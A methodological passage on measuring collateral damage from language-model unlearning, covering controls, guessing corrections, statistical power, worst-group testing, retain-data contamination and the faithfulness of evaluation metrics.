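A damage score is the difference between two measurements, and either can change for reasons other than damage. A harder prompt, a lucky guess or a method that stopped early can create an apparent loss or hide a real one. Testers can rule out most of these errors with little effort, often just by running the original model again.

### Altered prompts need the original model too

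Suppose a tester adds a distractor to a set of questions and gets these scores:

| Model | Plain questions | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 71% |
| Altered | 78% | 63% |

The distractor lowers the altered model's score by 15 points and the original model's by 9, so only 6 of the 15 points come from the intervention. A user who writes such prompts would lose the 8 points shown as the gap in the last column, which combines those 6 points with the 2-point gap on plain questions.

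The control can also raise the estimate of damage. On CounterFact+, the unedited model's score fell, so a tester without the control would have overstated the damage. The unmodified Zephyr-7B, however, generally did better when "SARS-CoV-2" replaced a wrong option, so leaving out the control there would have understated the damage.

### Counting only what the model knew

Guessing makes losses look smaller. On a four-option test, a model that knows 40 of 100 answers will guess about 15 more, for a score of 55. If it then loses half its knowledge, it knows 20 and guesses about 20 more, for a score of 40. Its score has fallen by about a quarter, but its knowledge has fallen by half. The usual correction is

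share known ≈ (accuracy − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) applies this correction to retained accuracy and counts anything below chance as zero. Zephyr-7B's raw accuracy in virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which becomes a fall from 36.5% to 1.2% after correction. This suggests that the model lost nearly everything it knew about the subject, rather than about half. The correction is approximate, because a model that can rule out two options guesses better than chance.

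The same paper multiplies corrected retained accuracy by a forgetting score to get a single figure, which depends heavily on the starting model. Zephyr-7B's original MMLU accuracy of 58.1% is 0.44 after correction, so even perfect forgetting with no damage would score only 0.44. Dividing by the original model's corrected accuracy would fix this.

Losses look small when the starting score is low, even if guessing is impossible. If the original model answers 33% of the questions correctly, losing a tenth of what it knew lowers the score by only about three points. Testers can instead keep only the questions the original model answered correctly and report the share that the changed model gets wrong, as Chang and Lee did.

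This selection needs its own control. In the example above, 15 of the 55 correct answers were lucky guesses. If the tester shuffles the options and asks those 55 questions again, the original model will get about 40 + 15/4 ≈ 44 right, so an unchanged model seems to have lost a fifth of its knowledge. The tester can correct for this by selecting the questions with one run of the original model and taking the baseline from a second. The selection also leaves out any questions that only the altered model gets right, so the score on the full set is still worth reporting.

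### Equal forgetting

Most methods do more damage the longer they run, so a method can look safe because it stopped early. Here are two invented methods, with damage in points on the retained questions:

| Accuracy left on the target | Damage from method A | Damage from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 40% | 3 | 4 |
| 30% | 9 | 5 |

Method A does less damage if both methods stop at 40%, but method B does less if both continue to 30%. If a paper compared A at 40% with B at 30%, it would report damage of 3 for A and 5 for B, and A would look safer only because it had forgotten less.

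Peleg and colleagues' search for good settings on Ministral-3-3B shows a similar reversal. The table gives the percentage of SUITE's retain questions answered correctly after the model unlearned the Challenger disaster. The original model scored 58.5%.

| Facts still recoverable | Settings varied | JensUn | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Learning rate | 55.2 | 57.2 |
| 0% | Learning rate | 51.7 | 49.4 |
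| 0% | Balance between forgetting and retention | 52.0 | 54.2 |

JensUn++ leads at 12% and trails at 0% when only the learning rate changes. Adjusting the balance between forgetting and retention puts it ahead again. A fair comparison therefore needs each method's best settings at each level of forgetting. The differences are about two points and come from single runs, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

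To draw whole trade-off curves, Wybitul and colleagues ran four to six settings of each method with five random seeds. They plotted the rise in loss on retained text against the rise on biology, each relative to the model's starting loss. They stopped a run once its loss on biology exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles by more than a small margin. They argue that beyond this point, a rising loss reflects general degradation rather than the removal of biology. This gives a principled place to end the curve, but it requires a model trained without biology articles for comparison.

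When each method has produced only one finished model, the tester can blend that model's weights with the original model's. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) adjusted the blend until every model scored the same on retained data, then compared how much each had forgotten. In their example, the gradient ascent model had at first forgotten more and the NPO model had retained more, so neither was clearly better. After blending, the NPO model had forgotten more. To measure damage, a tester would instead blend until forgetting is equal. Blending generally reduces forgetting, so the other models have to be brought down to the level of the one that forgot least.

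Two models that match on one kind of question may not have forgotten equally overall. After training on LKF\*, direct questions recovered 4% of the Challenger facts from the RMU model and none from the GradDiff model, but with reverse and indirect questions included, the figures were 100% and 16%. Later training can also change the match. When Peleg and colleagues trained a GradDiff model further on its retain questions, the share of recoverable facts rose from 38% to 62%. Testers should therefore measure forgetting and damage on the same final model.

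### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an intervention lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (80% power), with no more than a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. If the two models answer different questions, each needs about

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900 questions

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power.

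Far fewer questions are enough if both models answer the same ones, because only questions on which the models differ count as evidence. If the altered model loses 5% of the questions and gains 2%, the test needs about

7.85 × (lost + gained) / (lost − gained)² = 7.85 × 0.07 / 0.03² ≈ 610 questions

SUITE as a whole meets this standard, but its separate categories don't. Scores for lexical questions move in steps of two points, which implies 50 questions. Scores for same-form and general questions move in steps of one, which implies 100 of each. The last column assumes that the altered model gains 2% of the questions, and is only a rough guide for the smallest sets.

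| SUITE test set | Questions | Smallest net loss detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 25 | 35 points |
| Lexical | 50 | 19 points |
| Same form | 100 | 11 points |
| General knowledge | 100 | 11 points |
| Tiers 1–10 together | 250 | 5 points |
| All retain questions | 650 | 3 points |

When very few answers change, an exact calculation is better. If the intervention had no real effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Counting the opposite result too, six losses and no gains would then happen by chance about 3% of the time, and five losses and no gains about 6% of the time. So on a set of 25 questions, a model must lose at least six correct answers before that probability drops below 5%. For the fall from 11 correct answers to none in tier 0, it is about one in 1,000. For JensUn++'s fall from 11 to 9 after training on SUITE, it is well above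 5%, so that fall is weak evidence of any loss.

The same problem affects the five-point drop in college biology that Li and colleagues found after RMU. MMLU has 144 questions on that subject, too few to detect a drop smaller than about eight points.

Rewording the questions adds less information than it seems to. Singh and colleagues asked each of 100 retain questions in seven wordings, which gave 700 replies. But a model that has lost a fact will probably fail most of the wordings. If the results for two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the 700 replies are worth about

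700 / (1 + 6 × 0.6) ≈ 152 independent questions

Adding test questions also cannot remove differences between training runs. If each of two methods has a score that varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between single runs of the two has a standard deviation of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points, however many questions the test has. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to about 1.3 points.

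### Worst groups and lucky finds

An average score can hide a large loss on a small group of questions, as the overall MMLU score did with virology. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separate scores for retained examples close to the target and for the other retained examples.

How the loss is spread within a group also matters. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the average loss on the forgotten examples steady while they repaired similar retained ones. Accuracy on the forgotten examples still rose, because the loss became very low on some and higher on others. For example, if four answers each have a loss of 2, the model gives each a probability of about 14%. If two have a loss of 0.1 and two have a loss of 3.9, the average is the same, but the model gives each of the first two a probability of about 90%. An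 average over retained questions can hide severe damage in the same way, but reporting the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions would reveal it.

Searching many groups for damage produces false alarms. If a tester checks all 57 MMLU subjects at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about three will still appear to have changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁷ ≈ 95%, if the subjects are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each subject is tested at about the 0.09% level. In the earlier example, this raises the number of questions needed per subject from 610 to about 1,350.

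Zephyr-7B's loss in virology remains significant after the correction. MMLU has 166 virology questions, so the scores correspond to 87 right answers before RMU and 43 after. In the least favourable case, the model got all 87 of those questions wrong after RMU and 43 others right. Even then, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 9,000 tests.

The worst group also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a model newly fails 5% of SUITE's questions and newly answers another 5% correctly, so its overall score is unchanged. In a tier of 25 questions, the net change has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the score of the worst of the 16 tiers will fall by about 11 points on average. To avoid this, a tester can use half the questions to find the worst groups and the other half to measure them. A group chosen in advance, such as tier 0, does not need this precaution.

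### Keeping test neighbours out of the retain data

Retain training mainly repairs the examples it covers, so a test that reuses those examples will miss most of the damage. The table shows how large the difference can be in Peleg and colleagues' models. It gives the percentage of retain questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly before and after it unlearned all four SUITE targets together.

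| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO | 93.8 | 50.6 |
| PDU | 94.9 | 52.4 |
| JensUn++ | 47.3 | 51.9 |

On the training questions, NPO seems to have doubled the model's knowledge. On new ones, it lowered the score slightly.

TOFU reuses training questions in its tests. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with paraphrases, so that a model can't pass by recognising the exact wording. But like LKF\*'s reworded questions, a paraphrase still tests a fact from the retain data. Testing whether other knowledge survived requires new facts, preferably including some about subjects that the retain data never mentions. It is safest to choose the test subjects first and then remove them from the retain data.

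Peleg and colleagues tuned every method's settings on the Challenger disaster, so SUITE's other targets provide a cleaner test. The tuning doesn't seem to have inflated JensUn++'s results. After JensUn++ removed all four targets from Llama in sequence, the tier 0 score fell by 12 points for Challenger, by 4 for Britney Spears and not at all for Steve Jobs.

### Testing the metrics themselves

All these precautions assume that the score responds to the loss of knowledge. To test this for 12 scores, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small Llama models on data that included facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, and another 30 on data without the true facts about them. Some models learned the facts from biographies and others from questions and answers.

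A score is faithful if it separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. Dorna and colleagues measure this by the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it. That probability is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

A score is robust if the conclusion drawn from it still holds after the model changes. One test trains both the unlearned model and a model that never saw the forgotten facts on those facts, then compares how much their scores rise. If the score rises by 0.5 in the unlearned model and by 0.2 in the other, robustness is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The unlearned model's larger rise suggests that it still had knowledge the score did not detect. The other test stores the weights at lower precision, which should not bring any knowledge back.

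Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly, performed best overall. Its faithfulness was 0.92, compared with 0.79 for ROUGE. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, had the highest faithfulness at 0.95 but scored only 0.43 on the retraining test.

All 12 scores measure forgetting. Dorna and colleagues used retained utility only to exclude models that had lost more than 20% of it and, later, to rank methods. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence about which measures of retained utility are faithful or robust.

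A combined score can easily hide damage. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, which put SimNPO first and GradDiff last. When they left privacy out, GradDiff came first, although it had lost about a fifth of the original model's utility. By the same measure, SimNPO lost no utility, whereas in Singh and colleagues' experiment it nearly always made the model's replies worse. The two experiments used different data and models, but Dorna and colleagues' utility score also checks fluency only on prompts related to the forget set, so it could miss poor writing elsewhere.

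Wang and colleagues came closer to testing measures of retention. They computed five scores on both forgotten and retained data, before and after four kinds of attack, including retraining and prompts designed to draw out hidden knowledge. They argued that a good score should rank models in roughly the same order before and after an attack. Extraction strength did best overall. Under an attack that reads answers from the model's middle layers, perplexity on retained data before the attack correlated negatively with perplexity after it. But stability doesn't show that a score is sensitive to damage, since a score that never changed would be perfectly robust, as Dorna and colleagues point out.

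The newer tests still concentrate on forgetting. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends Dorna and colleagues' method to 20 scores and 150 unlearned models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the method to 13 scores for a model that also processes images. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, ranked first in that test and ROUGE-L second, whereas ROUGE ranked only eighth of 12 in the original study, so the best score for one kind of model may not be the best for another. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes that the failures of both forgetting and retention scores remain largely unexplored.

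Peleg and colleagues checked one measure of utility, the win rate, against human judgment. Fourteen participants judged a sample of the pairs of replies that a language model had compared. The unlearned models' average win rate was 47.3% when judged by the language model and 44.1% when judged by the participants. But the language model rated PDU higher than the participants did and JensUn++ lower, so it could put methods in the wrong order. Reversing the order of the replies also changed its verdict in 55% of cases, excluding pairs it called a tie both times. Peleg and colleagues therefore counted a win only if the same reply won in both positions.

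Dorna and colleagues' design would also work for damage scores. A tester could train one group of models on a full set of neighbour facts and another on the same set with a tenth of them removed, then check whether a score separates the two groups. Suppose three complete models score 76, 80 and 82, and three incomplete ones score 70, 74 and 78. The complete model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score's faithfulness is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. Repeating this with fewer facts removed would show how much knowledge a model can lose without the score separating the groups.
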